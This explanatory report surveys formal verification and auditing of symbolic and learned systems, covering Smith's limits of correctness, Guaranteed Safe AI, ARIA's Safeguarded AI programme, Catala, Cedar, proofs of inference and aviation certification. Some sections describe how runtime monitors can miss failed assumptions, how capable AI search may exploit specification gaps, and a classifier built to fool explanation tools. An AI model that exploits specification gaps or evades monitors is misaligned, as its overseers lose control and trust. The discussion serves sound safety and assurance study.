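Hand-written programs have a related problem whenever their task concerns the world. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) opens with an incident from 5 October 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar was picking up reflections from the rising moon. The people who assessed the report doubted it, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

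Smith argues that a proof of correctness would probably not have prevented the false alarm. Designers write both the program and its specification in terms of a model of the world, and in this case the model did not allow for the moon. A proof can show that the program fits the specification, but it does not cover the relation between the model and the world. Smith says no theory of that relation exists. He wants computer scientists to replace "correctness" with "relative consistency", because a proof only shows that two formal descriptions agree.

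A specification can fail even when the task is purely mathematical. In one of Smith's examples, a program must split a number C into two factors, A and B, and the specification requires A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but is useless. If the programmer adds that neither factor may be 1, the program can return −1 and −14. People can at least hope to finish correcting the specification when the task is mathematical. The two conditions for sorting are complete because sorting involves only lists and numbers.

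For physical objects, the list of conditions has no obvious end. Smith imagines a contract that requires a refrigerator to stay between 3 and 6 degrees and use no more than 200 watts. The contract should also exclude a cold plastic bag and a machine that throws objects at anyone who opens it. A refrigerator should not fail the contract because a customer puts a working toaster inside. Human readers fill these gaps with common sense, but a verifier uses only the written conditions.

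Smith wrote that verification could handle programs of up to several hundred lines. The proofs of seL4 and CompCert have since gone far beyond that, but a larger proof would not have corrected a model that left out the moon. Smith also described a practical benefit of verification that still applies: people who attempt a proof have to state their model explicitly, and they often find mistakes in the process.

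#### Names that promise too much

The names in a program can make its rules seem to contain more of their subject than they do. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised AI researchers for using such names, which he called "wishful mnemonics". In a passage quoted in the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he says that a researcher who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question. He recommends calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believes that it understands something.

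The essay *Truly Part of You* describes another of McDermott's examples, in which a program links two symbols, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND, to store the fact that happiness is a state of mind. If someone renames the second symbol G1073, the program works exactly as before, but it seems much less likely to represent an idea about happiness.

The same test works on specifications. Suppose a verifier proves "the robot never performs a harmful action", where the specification defines a harmful action as applying more than 50 newtons of force to a person. With the name removed, the theorem becomes "the robot never performs a G0035 action", and it guarantees only that the robot stays within the 50-newton limit. The robot could still lock someone in a room. A network's output labelled "pedestrian" has the same weakness, because the label is only a name for a number.

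Symbolic programs do have the advantage that, unlike with the network's label, someone has usually written the rules behind a name, so a critic can read them and object to the limit of 50 newtons.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof to the effects of powerful AI systems on the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues define a family of approaches with three components:

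- A **world model** describes how the AI system's surroundings behave and how the system affects them.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation. In the crosswind car, a very small example, the world model is the rules of motion and the limits on wind and sensor error, the safety specification is that the car stays on the road, and the verifier is Marabou and Agda together.

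#### Objections and replies

One objection is that the guarantee can be no better than the world model. If the wind in the car example shifts by 2 instead of 1, the limit on the car's position becomes 1.25 + 0.75 + 2 = 4 metres from the centre, and the car may leave the road without contradicting any theorem. Probabilistic guarantees have the same problem. If a verifier proves a risk of at most one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the best overall limit on the risk is slightly above 1%, and improving the proof would hardly change it.

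In a 2024 critique of such proposals, Andrew Dickson similarly argued that proofs apply to models of the physical world and that people lack models accurate enough to support strong guarantees about the most serious threats from AI.

According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a world model needs only as much detail as the specification and the system's intended setting require. It should include every future effect that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more possibilities than can occur. They also permit several world models at once, so that a guarantee need not depend on a single description. These replies are persuasive for a factory robot behind a fence, but less so for an AI system that talks to millions of people. Nobody can list all the relevant effects of such a system, and a model that allows for every human reaction would have the same problem as the model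 in which any car may swerve.

Another objection is that a safety specification may omit something people care about. Smith's factoring program returned 1 and 14 by accident, but a capable AI system that searches for the best way to satisfy a formula may systematically find outcomes that the formula allows and people don't want. A more powerful search makes omissions more dangerous, and formal definitions of concepts such as harm or human welfare are likely to have many. This is a reason to prove narrower statements, such as that a program never reveals a secret key, instead of trying to prove that an AI system is good.

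#### ARIA's programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas so far, *Safeguarded AI*, has moved towards narrower statements. It is a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. Dalrymple founded the programme, and its original plan in early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. He hoped that this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", which would check its actions against a specification.

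In November 2025 the agency stopped funding a planned team that would have developed specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. The agency moved the £18 million for that work to tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned funding round for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus. It also said events had refuted its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

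Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple advises it. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by letting large numbers of AI agents write software along with proofs that it is correct. A call for teams to build and attack verified security components closed on 1 July 2026, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

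The agency's stated reasons for the change are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity, not the difficulty of writing specifications. But the change also reduces that difficulty. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in late 2025 was a verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure, and engineers can define exactly which messages such a firewall should let through and which it should block.

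Ammann notes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. The programme therefore funds work on tools for finding hidden assumptions, and on fair ways for the people affected to decide which risks are acceptable. For complex scientific models, such as those of climate or epidemics, Ammann suggests the aim may have to change from correctness to consistency, which is close to what Smith proposed in 1985.

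### Proof as one layer of defence

Many supporters of formal methods treat proof as one protection among several. Wing calls it only one approach to trustworthy AI, and Smith describes a proof as at best an addition to experience with a system in use. The protections are usually compared to slices of Swiss cheese, which have holes in different places, so a stack of them may have no hole all the way through. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, while tests, human judgement and restrictions on what a system can do may catch errors in the specification itself. In 1960, human judgement provided that protection when a group of people found the attack implausible.

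In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that provably safe systems were the only path to controllable general AI, because other safeguards might fail against a system much more intelligent than people. If they are right about those safeguards, gaps in the world model and specification become more serious, because no other layer would reliably catch what the proof leaves out.

Ammann's plan also includes a monitor that checks during operation whether observations still fit the world model. For the crosswind car, a monitor could predict the next reading as 2r − q + c. If the model's assumptions hold, the wind causes an error of at most 1 metre, and the three sensor readings add at most 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1 metre. A difference of more than 2 metres between the predicted and actual readings therefore proves that an assumption has failed, and the car can slow down or alert its driver.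 But if the wind causes an error of 1.5 metres and the sensor happens to be accurate, the difference is only 1.5 metres, so the monitor raises no alarm even though the wind has exceeded the limit on which the proof depends.

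## What can an auditor check in a symbolic system and in a learned one?

An audit examines decisions that a system has already made, whereas safety authorities approve some systems before anyone uses them. Scherlis (2025), in *Promises, Promises*, a set of slides on AI and certification, lists auditability under symbolic AI and opacity under modern statistical AI. How far this contrast holds depends on what the auditor wants to know:

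- Did this system produce this output?
- Which rule led to it?
- Would the system treat a like case alike?
- Does the system obey the policy in every case?

The French family benefits agency, the CNAF, has used both a symbolic system and a learned one. The symbolic system calculates payments from legal rules. The learned system has scored millions of recipients since 2010 by their alleged risk of fraud, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France’s Mass Profiling Machine*. The agency selects more than 100,000 people a year for special investigations, nearly seven in ten of them because of a high score.

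### A rule and a score

Here is a small benefit rule:

```
Article 1: a household receives 200 euros a month.
Article 2: if its income is above 3,000 euros, it receives 100 instead.
Article 3: if it has three or more children, it receives 300 instead.
```

A learned scoring model adds up the weights of whichever facts are true, and flags the household for inspection if the total is at least 3:

```
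income varied last year    2.1
single parent              1.6
unemployed                 1.3
rents its home             0.4
```

Suppose a household has an income of 2,500 euros and four children, and all four facts in the second list are true of it. It receives 300 euros, and its score of 5.4 gets it flagged. For both the rule and the score, an auditor can check that the system produced this output by running the program again on the recorded facts.

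An auditor looking for the rule behind each output can trace the payment to Article 3, but the flag only to a sum of fitted weights. No legislator decided that a varying income is a reason for inspection.

Someone has to decide which differences should not matter before an auditor can check whether like cases are treated alike. If nationality should not matter, both programs pass a simple check because neither uses it. But if most single parents are women, the weight of 1.6 raises women's scores on average, even though the model has no information about anyone's sex. A written rule can have the same effect, but the legislator's reasons for it are usually on record.

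The auditor can check the benefit rule in every case by going through the combinations of its conditions. This shows that a household with an income of 3,500 euros and three children meets the conditions of both Article 2 and Article 3, and the law does not settle which applies. The auditor can also list all 16 combinations of facts for the score, but has nothing to compare the results with, because the policy is to find fraud and none of the four facts determines whether a household has committed it.

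### Catala

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, present a programming language for laws of this kind. Legal texts usually state a general case first and its exceptions later, sometimes pages later. Catala has a construct with the same structure, called a default term. The benefit rule becomes

⟨ ⟨income > 3000 :− 100⟩, ⟨children ≥ 3 :− 300⟩ | true :− 200 ⟩

The semantics of this term has three cases. If no exception applies, the result is the general value, 200. If exactly one exception applies, the result is that exception's value. If two or more apply, the program stops with a conflict error, even if they would give the same amount. Once lawyers have settled which exception takes precedence, the programmer can write that into the code.

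Programmers put each piece of Catala code directly below the article of law it translates. When the program runs, its log links each step to the relevant place in the law, so an auditor can find the rule behind a payment. Catala's designers also proved that the main translation step in the compiler preserves meaning. The proof is about a model of that step, which they compared by eye with the roughly 100 lines of real code.

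They also tested whether lawyers could check Catala code. Eighteen law students with no programming experience read a translation of part of the US tax code in which the researchers had replaced a ≤ with a ≥. At the end of a two-hour session, seven said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says, but only two of them had spotted the error. The other five were willing to certify a faulty program that they could read. The designers call the result very encouraging after so little training.

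#### Findings about the French rules

The designers then translated the rules for French family benefits into about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. Their results matched those of the state's online simulator, except that the simulator did not handle children in the care of social services. They therefore read its source code, which belongs to the open-source project OpenFisca, and found that a missing exception made it apply an income cap to single-child families in overseas territories, who are exempt. The code was corrected after they reported the error. Their paper calls this a bug in the official implementation, but it was in a simulator, and the CNAF calculates actual payments with its own software.

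That software is much harder to examine. *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code* (Merigoux, 2022) reports that it contains 6.9 million lines of COBOL, a programming language from 1959. In *Règles, calcul et politique*, Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022) describe trying to check the part that calculates housing benefits against the law. They found the published code unreadable, and a newer part was unpublished and written in a proprietary language. They wrote their own version instead, which took 50 hours of joint work by a lawyer and a programmer and 120 hours of research and other tasks.

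This work revealed mistakes in the regulations themselves. One order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, and a table of figures was missing. The government corrected both in July 2022. The team also found that the claim form asked for a child's date of conception, which is medical information, probably because this made the calculation easier. *Rules, Computation and Politics*, a paper on the same investigation, identifies three kinds of unnoticed choice by programmers: imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization". The team could not establish whether the CNAF's program pays everyone the right amount.

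#### Searching for conflicts

*CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) automates the search for cases in which a Catala program has no answer or more than one. The tool runs the program on one input and records the conditions that determined its path. It then reverses one of those conditions and uses a constraint solver to find an input that fits. For the benefit rule, it might start with an income of 2,500 euros and one child. Reversing the condition on children gives a household with three children, and then reversing the condition on income leads to the conflict between Articles 2 and 3.

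For French rental housing benefits, the tool generated 186,390 test cases in 6 hours and 37 minutes and found one conflict. One exception applies to people who rent a single bedroom and another to people who share a flat, and someone who shares a bedroom with roommates meets the conditions of both. Merigoux had already found this conflict by hand and asked the public administrations, which considered the case unlikely and gave no ruling. In another experiment, the tool found all 20 errors that the researchers had planted in versions of the program.

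These tests can reveal a missing or conflicting answer, but a lawyer still has to judge whether each amount is legally right. At one minute each, checking all 186,390 cases would take more than 3,100 hours. The tool makes the work a little easier by choosing round sums where it can, such as $11,000 instead of $10,000.01.

Ambiguity can also come from dates. One month after 31 January could be 28 February or 1 March, which matters to someone who claims on 1 March. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) describes an automatic check for whether such a choice can change the result of a Catala program.

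### Cedar

Cedar is Amazon's language for access policies, which determine who may do what in an application. In a task-list application, for example, one policy might permit people to do anything with lists they own, while another might forbid interns from creating lists. The Cedar engine allows a request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does.

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, explain how the developers checked this engine. They wrote a model of it in the proof assistant Lean, with 1,673 lines of code, and proved seven properties:

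- If any forbid policy applies, the engine denies the request.
- If no permit policy applies, it denies the request.
- If it allows a request, some permit policy applied.
- The order of the policies and any duplicates make no difference.
- To save time, the engine can consider only the policies relevant to a request, and this never changes the decision.
- If Cedar's validator, which checks policies before use, accepts a policy, running that policy never causes a type error.
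- Every function terminates.

The validator matters for security because the engine ignores any policy that causes an error. If a forbid policy misspelled a list's `owner` as `pwner`, the engine would skip the policy and might allow a request that it should block. The validator is meant to catch such misspellings before the engine evaluates the policy.

Customers use a separate engine, written in 15,693 lines of Rust, and the developers have not proved it correct. Instead, they run it and the Lean model on millions of random inputs and look for differences. They also test some properties of the Rust program directly, for example that printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy.

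Work on the proofs revealed 4 bugs, all in the validator. Testing found another 21, 10 through comparisons with the Lean model and 11 through direct tests of properties. These figures do not show that testing is the better method, because the proofs covered a small model, while the tests also covered parts of the Rust program that have no model, such as the parser. Many of the tests also needed the model to supply the right answers. *Cedar* (2024), the paper that presents the language, reports that writing the specification revealed other subtle bugs.

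Auditors can also use Cedar's semantics to compare policies. A tool translates two sets of policies into logical formulas, and a solver searches for a request that one set allows and the other denies. If no such request exists, the two sets give the same decision on every possible request. An auditor can therefore check that an edit meant only to tidy up the policies has not changed anyone's access. The company still has to decide what access people should have, such as whether interns should be able to create lists.

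An auditor without access to a program's code can use a similar comparison. *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology* describes a way to audit tools that screen people for government benefits. The auditors generate test households, enter them into the tool, calculate the right answers with their own code for the eligibility rules, and look for cases where the tool's answers differ. This would work equally well on a learned screening tool, since the right answers come from the rules.

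### When disclosure is not enough

An auditor can understand each line of a large rule base and still not understand the whole. If a rule has 20 exceptions that can apply independently, there are more than a million combinations, too many to picture by reading the rule. Older programs are often even harder to understand. The French income tax program that Merigoux and two colleagues reverse-engineered had 80,000 lines in a language used nowhere else, along with 6,000 lines of C that directly changed tens of thousands of shared variables. To understand one line that uses a shared variable, a reader may need to know every other line that can change it.

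Formal proofs can be just as hard to read. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, trained a small network to explain financial compliance proof certificates in plain English. A second network reconstructs each certificate from the explanation, and an exact comparison with the original exposes unsupported claims. Of 420 explanations, 90.0% passed, compared with 76.1% for the best pair of large language models. The explanations that failed might mislead an auditor who read only the English, but the comparison identifies them.

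*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and six colleagues, argues that disclosing source code is neither sufficient nor always necessary for accountability. Even experts may be unable to predict a program's behaviour from its code, and disclosure does not establish that the published program made the decision in question. Disclosure can also do harm by exposing personal data or helping people evade a tax audit.

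Kroll and colleagues give the example of a visa lottery in which an official runs a fair program repeatedly until a friend wins, then publishes the program and the result of the last run. The code would not reveal the fraud. They propose that agencies design systems from the start so that outsiders can check what they call procedural regularity, meaning that the agency applied the same announced procedure in every case. For the lottery, the agency could commit in advance to its program and a secret random number, then combine that number with one drawn in public after the commitment.

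### Logs, replay and proofs of inference

If a learned model's output is repeatable, an auditor can replay a logged decision. A matching output shows that the log is consistent, but not which model the operator used. The operator could have made the decision with one set of weights and later written a log for another set that gives the same result.

A cryptographic commitment closes this gap. The agency combines the weights W with a secret random number r, computes a short code C from them, and publishes C before making any decisions. In practice nobody can find different weights that give the same code, so the agency cannot change W later without detection. For an input x and an output y, it can then prove the following statement without revealing W:

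there are W and r such that commit(W, r) = C and f(W, x) = y

This is a proof of inference. For the flagged household, it would show that the committed weights and threshold turn these four facts into a flag. It would not show that the facts are true, that the threshold is lawful or that the weights are fair. A model that flagged every household would produce equally valid proofs.

Most of these methods use whole numbers, so engineers first convert the weights, for instance from 2.1 to 21 tenths. Converting a neural network's weights usually involves rounding. The proof then applies to the converted network, so the agency would have to use that version for its decisions too.

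A proof for a score with four weights takes seconds at most, but proofs for language models still take much longer. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. The pass itself takes about a second or less on a modern graphics processor. The proof is smaller than 200 kilobytes and takes seconds to check. A 2025 paper on zkPyTorch reported about 150 seconds per token for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using one processor core. At that speed, proving a 500-token answer would take about 21 hours. Special chips that sign a statement of what they ran need much less computation, but the auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

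La Quadrature du Net's *CAF* criticises the CNAF for presenting its fraud score as a tool against fraud but training it to predict overpayments. Overpayments are concentrated among single parents, people in unstable situations and recipients of minimum benefits, partly because the rules for those benefits are so complex. Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition* describes a joint audit that found evidence of direct and indirect discrimination against groups protected by French law. A valid proof of inference for every score would not have answered either criticism, because neither is about whether the agency did the arithmetic correctly.

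### Explanations after the fact

Many explanation methods estimate how much each feature contributed to a model's output by querying the model from outside. One of them, LIME, slightly changes the input many times and fits a simple formula to the resulting outputs. This formula can misrepresent the model. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that judged real people by race but used a harmless feature on the artificial inputs that these methods generate. The explanations often named the harmless feature.

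*Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) defines a logical language for questions about a model, such as whether a bank's model would ever accept a married applicant without children. Because the language has a formal semantics, a correctly computed answer is certain to be true of the model.

One thing the language can express is a sufficient reason, a set of features that fixes the output whatever the others are. For a case x, a set S is a sufficient reason if

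for every x′ that agrees with x on S, f(x′) = f(x)

For the flagged household, varying income and single parenthood are together a sufficient reason for the flag, because their weights add up to 3.7 and the other facts can only raise the total. Varying income and unemployment are also sufficient, with a total of 3.4. No single fact is enough, so these two pairs are the smallest sufficient reasons. Single parenthood, unemployment and renting are also sufficient, with a total of 3.3, and none of the three can be left out.

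A true explanation of this kind can still mislead. For example, the agency might tell the household that it was flagged because it has a single parent and a varying income. If the parent then proves that the income did not vary, the flag stays, because the remaining facts still add up to 3.3. The agency could also choose which of several sufficient reasons to disclose, and might prefer the one that sounds least objectionable.

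The computation needed to find a reason with no unnecessary features depends on the kind of model. A program can start with all the features and try to drop them one at a time. Each attempt requires a proof that the output stays the same for all values of the dropped features. This proof takes one addition for a sum of weights, but for a neural network it is a verification problem like those in the competition for network verifiers.

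Finding a smallest reason can be much harder, because the program may have to compare a huge number of sets. In 2020 Pablo Barceló and colleagues showed that a fast method exists for a single weighted sum, but that the problem is NP-hard for decision trees and probably harder still for networks with several layers. Decision trees are symbolic and are often considered easy to interpret. Arenas and colleagues also found that some simple questions in their language are intractable for decision trees and binary decision diagrams, even though both have an exact semantics and an auditor can easily follow the path for any one case.

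## How do safety standards certify software, and where do learned components not fit?

Aviation authorities approve the software in an airliner before the aircraft carries passengers. The main standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it. Developers who follow it document which code implements each requirement and which requirement each piece of code serves, then test the code against the requirements.

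### From requirement to code

The evidence that DO-178C requires depends on how much harm a failure could do. Safety engineers assess this for the whole aircraft and assign each piece of software a level from A to E. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, and level D software has to meet 26.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every statement, both outcomes of every decision, and the separate effect of each condition in a decision |
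| B | Hazardous | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No rule about code structure |
| E | No safety effect | The standard sets no objectives |

Suppose a pump must never receive a command above 10. For level C and above, developers refine this in steps:

- **High-level requirement:** the software passes on commands up to 10 unchanged and replaces larger ones with 10.
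- **Low-level requirement:** if x is greater than 10, set y to 10; otherwise set y to x.
- **Code:** `if x > 10 then y := 10 else y := x`

A reviewer can follow these links down to confirm that the developers implemented every requirement, or up to confirm that every line of code has a reason to be there. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* calls this level of documentation and testing the foundation of aviation software certification.

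Engineers derive the tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, the share of the code that those tests ran. Suppose someone has slipped an extra line into the clamp:

```
if x = 4711 then y := −1
else if x > 10 then y := 10
else y := x
```

Tests with 7, 10 and 13 pass. But a coverage tool reports that `y := −1` never ran, so the engineers look for a requirement that calls for it, find none, and remove the line. If they had found one, they would have added the missing test.

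Level A software needs a finer measure. Take the rule that advises a turn if an intruder is near and is also either ahead or closing. Two tests are enough to produce both outcomes, but engineers must also show that each of the three conditions can change the advice by itself. Four of the eight possible cases do this:

| Near? | Ahead? | Closing? | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | turn |
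| no | yes | no | clear |
| yes | no | no | clear |
| yes | no | yes | turn |

The top two rows differ only in whether the intruder is near, the bottom two only in whether it is closing, and the first and third only in whether it is ahead.

Full coverage does not prove that a program is correct. If a programmer types `x > 11` in the clamp, tests with 7 and 13 run both assignments and pass, although the program is wrong for x = 11. Measuring coverage mainly helps find code with no corresponding requirement and requirements that nobody has tested properly.

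### Proof as evidence

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C from the same year, lets developers use formal proofs in place of many reviews and tests. It sets three main conditions:

- The notation must have a precise, mathematically defined syntax and semantics.
- The method of analysis must be sound.
- The developers must state and justify every assumption.

An authority could not judge the evidence without the first condition. The proof that the clamp's output is at most 10 is valid for integers but fails for floating-point numbers, which include NaN. If the notation did not specify the type of x, the developers and the authority could agree on every line of the proof and still disagree about what it proved.

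A sound tool is acceptable even if it is incomplete, meaning that it sometimes stops without an answer, because engineers can use testing instead in those cases. A proof about source code also needs evidence that the compiler preserved the proven property, and DO-333 still requires some tests on the real hardware.

If proofs replace all the tests of a piece of code, developers have no test runs from which to measure coverage. They must instead show that they have proved each requirement in full, that the code contains no unused parts or unintended data flows, and that the set of requirements is complete, meaning that it specifies the required output for every input condition. The clamp's low-level requirement does this, whereas "y is at most 10" would not.

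Companies had used such proofs before the supplement existed. In 2009 Jean Souyris and colleagues described how Airbus had replaced unit tests with proofs for some of the A380's software.

### Where a network breaks the chain

Now suppose the developers replace the hand-written clamp with the learned one, y = x − 0.99 · ReLU(x − 10). The high-level requirement stays the same, but the detailed design is now a set of weights. No requirement explains the 0.99, which training produced because it gave a small error on the examples. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides from the committee writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, describes this as the central gap: the "low level design developed by the machine" does not trace directly to the function's purpose.

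The code that runs a network does trace to requirements. One layer looks like this:

```
for i := 1 to rows do
  s := b[i]
  for j := 1 to columns do s := s + A[i, j] * x[j]
  h[i] := max(s, 0)
```

The requirement "multiply the inputs by the weights, add the constants and apply ReLU" accounts for every line of the code. But the same code could implement a clamp or a pedestrian detector, because only the weights A and constants b are specific to the task. DO-178C has rules for data files that configure a program, but they assume that developers can check the values against requirements.

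A single test runs every line of this loop. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that, for neural networks in general, one test case can give 100% coverage, so coverage no longer shows whether testing was thorough.

A network can also hide the fault that coverage exposed in the program. Consider

y = x − ReLU(x − 10) − 11 · (ReLU(x − 4710) − 2 · ReLU(x − 4711) + ReLU(x − 4712))

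For whole numbers, the expression in brackets is 1 when x is 4711 and 0 otherwise. The network is therefore an exact clamp except at 4711, where it returns 10 − 11 = −1. The fault in the program was a line that no test reached, whereas the fault in the network is a few weights that it uses for every input.

In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, a measure for neural networks that counts how many neurons the tests activate. It doesn't help here because the single input x = 5,000 activates all four ReLUs and the network correctly returns 10, so one passing test achieves full coverage.

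#### DO-333 and networks

Formal proof does not depend on the structure of the code, so DO-333 might seem to avoid the problem. An exact definition of every operator would let a network meet DO-333's condition on notation, and the planned ONNX safety profile is meant to provide these definitions.

Soundness is harder to show for today's verifiers, because some gave wrong answers in the 2026 competition and some ignore rounding. Proof certificates would help, because DO-178C requires developers to qualify a tool only if they rely on its output without checking it. Developers could then check a large verifier's certificates with a small, trusted checker instead of qualifying the verifier itself.

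The greatest obstacle is the demand for a complete set of requirements. Many provable properties, including local robustness and monotonicity, leave most of a network's outputs unspecified. Proofs of these properties can support an application for approval, but they cannot replace testing and coverage the way DO-333 allows for the clamp. A network trained to reproduce a table, such as those for ACAS Xu, comes closer to meeting the demand because the table specifies the required output at every grid point.

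### The claim that AI is non-deterministic

*WG-114*, the web page of EUROCAE's working group on artificial intelligence, gives a different reason for special treatment: AI systems differ from other avionics software because they have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities".

This is misleading about the systems that the group's own draft standard covers. The draft covers only non-adaptive models, whose weights stay fixed after training. Such a model can give repeatable output if the hardware and the order of the arithmetic are also fixed. Bezzecchi and his co-authors, who discuss the same draft, write that the outputs of learned models are "neither random nor unpredictable".

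The phrase may come from the way people train and assess models. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two training runs produce different networks. Engineers also report performance as a statistic, such as 98% accuracy. But after training ends, the 2% of answers that are wrong can be the same every time.

Even a perfectly repeatable learned clamp would still have no requirement to which the weight 0.99 traces.

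### Learning assurance

EASA replaces the missing links with learning assurance, a planned programme of work meant to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, work on new data and tolerate disturbances.

EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation directors, explains that a flow-down of requirements may not fully describe a learned component's behaviour, and that nobody can separate this behaviour from the data and the learning process. The agency therefore asks for evidence about all of them. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the guidance, developers must, among other things:

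- show that the data are suitable for the intended operating conditions, with correct labels and no critical gaps
- record how they produced each version of the model, from raw data to final weights
- measure performance on independent data and give numerical limits on how much worse it may be in use
- show that small disturbances of the input do not upset the output
- show that converting the model for the aircraft's computer does not degrade it

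The last item matters even for a tiny network. If the aircraft's computer stores weights to one decimal place, the learned clamp's 0.99 becomes 1.0, and the output for x = 1,010 drops from 20 to 10. Here the rounding improves the output, but with other weights it could make the output worse.

A numerical limit on performance in use is known as a generalisation bound. One simple version comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. If a model gets a share e of n independent test inputs wrong, then with confidence 1 − δ its true error rate is at most

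e + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the square root is about 0.012. If the component gets 2% of those inputs wrong, then at that confidence its true error rate is at most 3.2%. Like the rule of three, this bound assumes that the inputs are drawn independently from the conditions of use. Ten thousand consecutive camera frames from one flight would not be independent, because each frame is nearly a copy of the one before.

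EASA's process adds a second V to the usual V-shaped diagram of development, in which requirements run down one side and verification runs up the other, to form a W. One V covers the data, the training and the checks on the trained model, and the other covers its implementation on real hardware. The agency prefers developers to rely as little as possible on the training software and to concentrate on the frozen model. CompCert handles register allocation in a similar way, but its checker has an exact criterion, the meaning of the program, and there is often no such criterion for a learned component.

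At first, EASA will accept only learned components that include no items at level A or B and that developers train offline from labelled examples. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that the agency does not specify which tools and processes developers should use, so how to meet its objectives remains open.

#### EASA's rules in 2026

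Most of this is still guidance. In November 2025 the agency published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, for detailed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported on 10 September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is intended to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

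In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft of the third issue of its concept paper, the guidance that prepares for these rules. Comments were due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, systems that operate with little or no human involvement, and symbolic AI.

The inclusion of symbolic AI complicates the contrast between symbolic and learned systems. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay about the draft, explains that EASA's category covers systems in which a reasoning engine derives conclusions from a knowledge base, but not ordinary programs whose rules someone wrote directly into traceable code. Every rule in a reasoning system may have a source even though nobody foresaw a particular conclusion. The earlier benefit rules are a small example, since each article is clear but nobody decided what a household that meets two exceptions should receive.

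According to the same essay, EASA proposes using a precise description of the conditions in which the system is meant to work as a "proxy" for traceability. For the learned clamp, the description could be "inputs from 0 to 20", so a simple check could reject an input of 1,010 before it reached the network. This protection is useful, but it provides less than a trace, which shows why the program returns 10 for x = 13. The description establishes only that the developers were supposed to gather evidence for the input 13.

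### ForMuLA

EASA has also examined whether formal methods can supply some of the evidence for learning assurance. In the ForMuLA project, which reported in April 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace applied these methods to a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground.

Experts can state these properties without knowing the right estimate. For example, if the signs of wear get worse and nothing else changes, the estimated life should not go up. In 2022 Collins also contributed a set of questions about such an estimator to VNN-COMP, covering robustness, monotonicity and requirements that inputs in a given range produce an estimate in a given range.

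EASA concludes that formal methods, together with statistical techniques, can help assess data quality and verify a model's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The project tied these uses to specific objectives in the agency's guidance. It also found that the tools need further development to handle larger applications, particularly models with many inputs.

These results show that proofs can meet some certification objectives for a real industrial network. The proofs still need to be combined with statistical evidence, because only data from bearings that have worn out can support an estimate of 300 hours for a particular bearing.

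### The FAA and the cruise-level adviser

The FAA is starting with individual products and intends to write general guidance later. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed once in use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing, and limits initial approvals to learned systems. Where existing methods are inadequate, the FAA and the applicant agree on a solution in a document called an issue paper.

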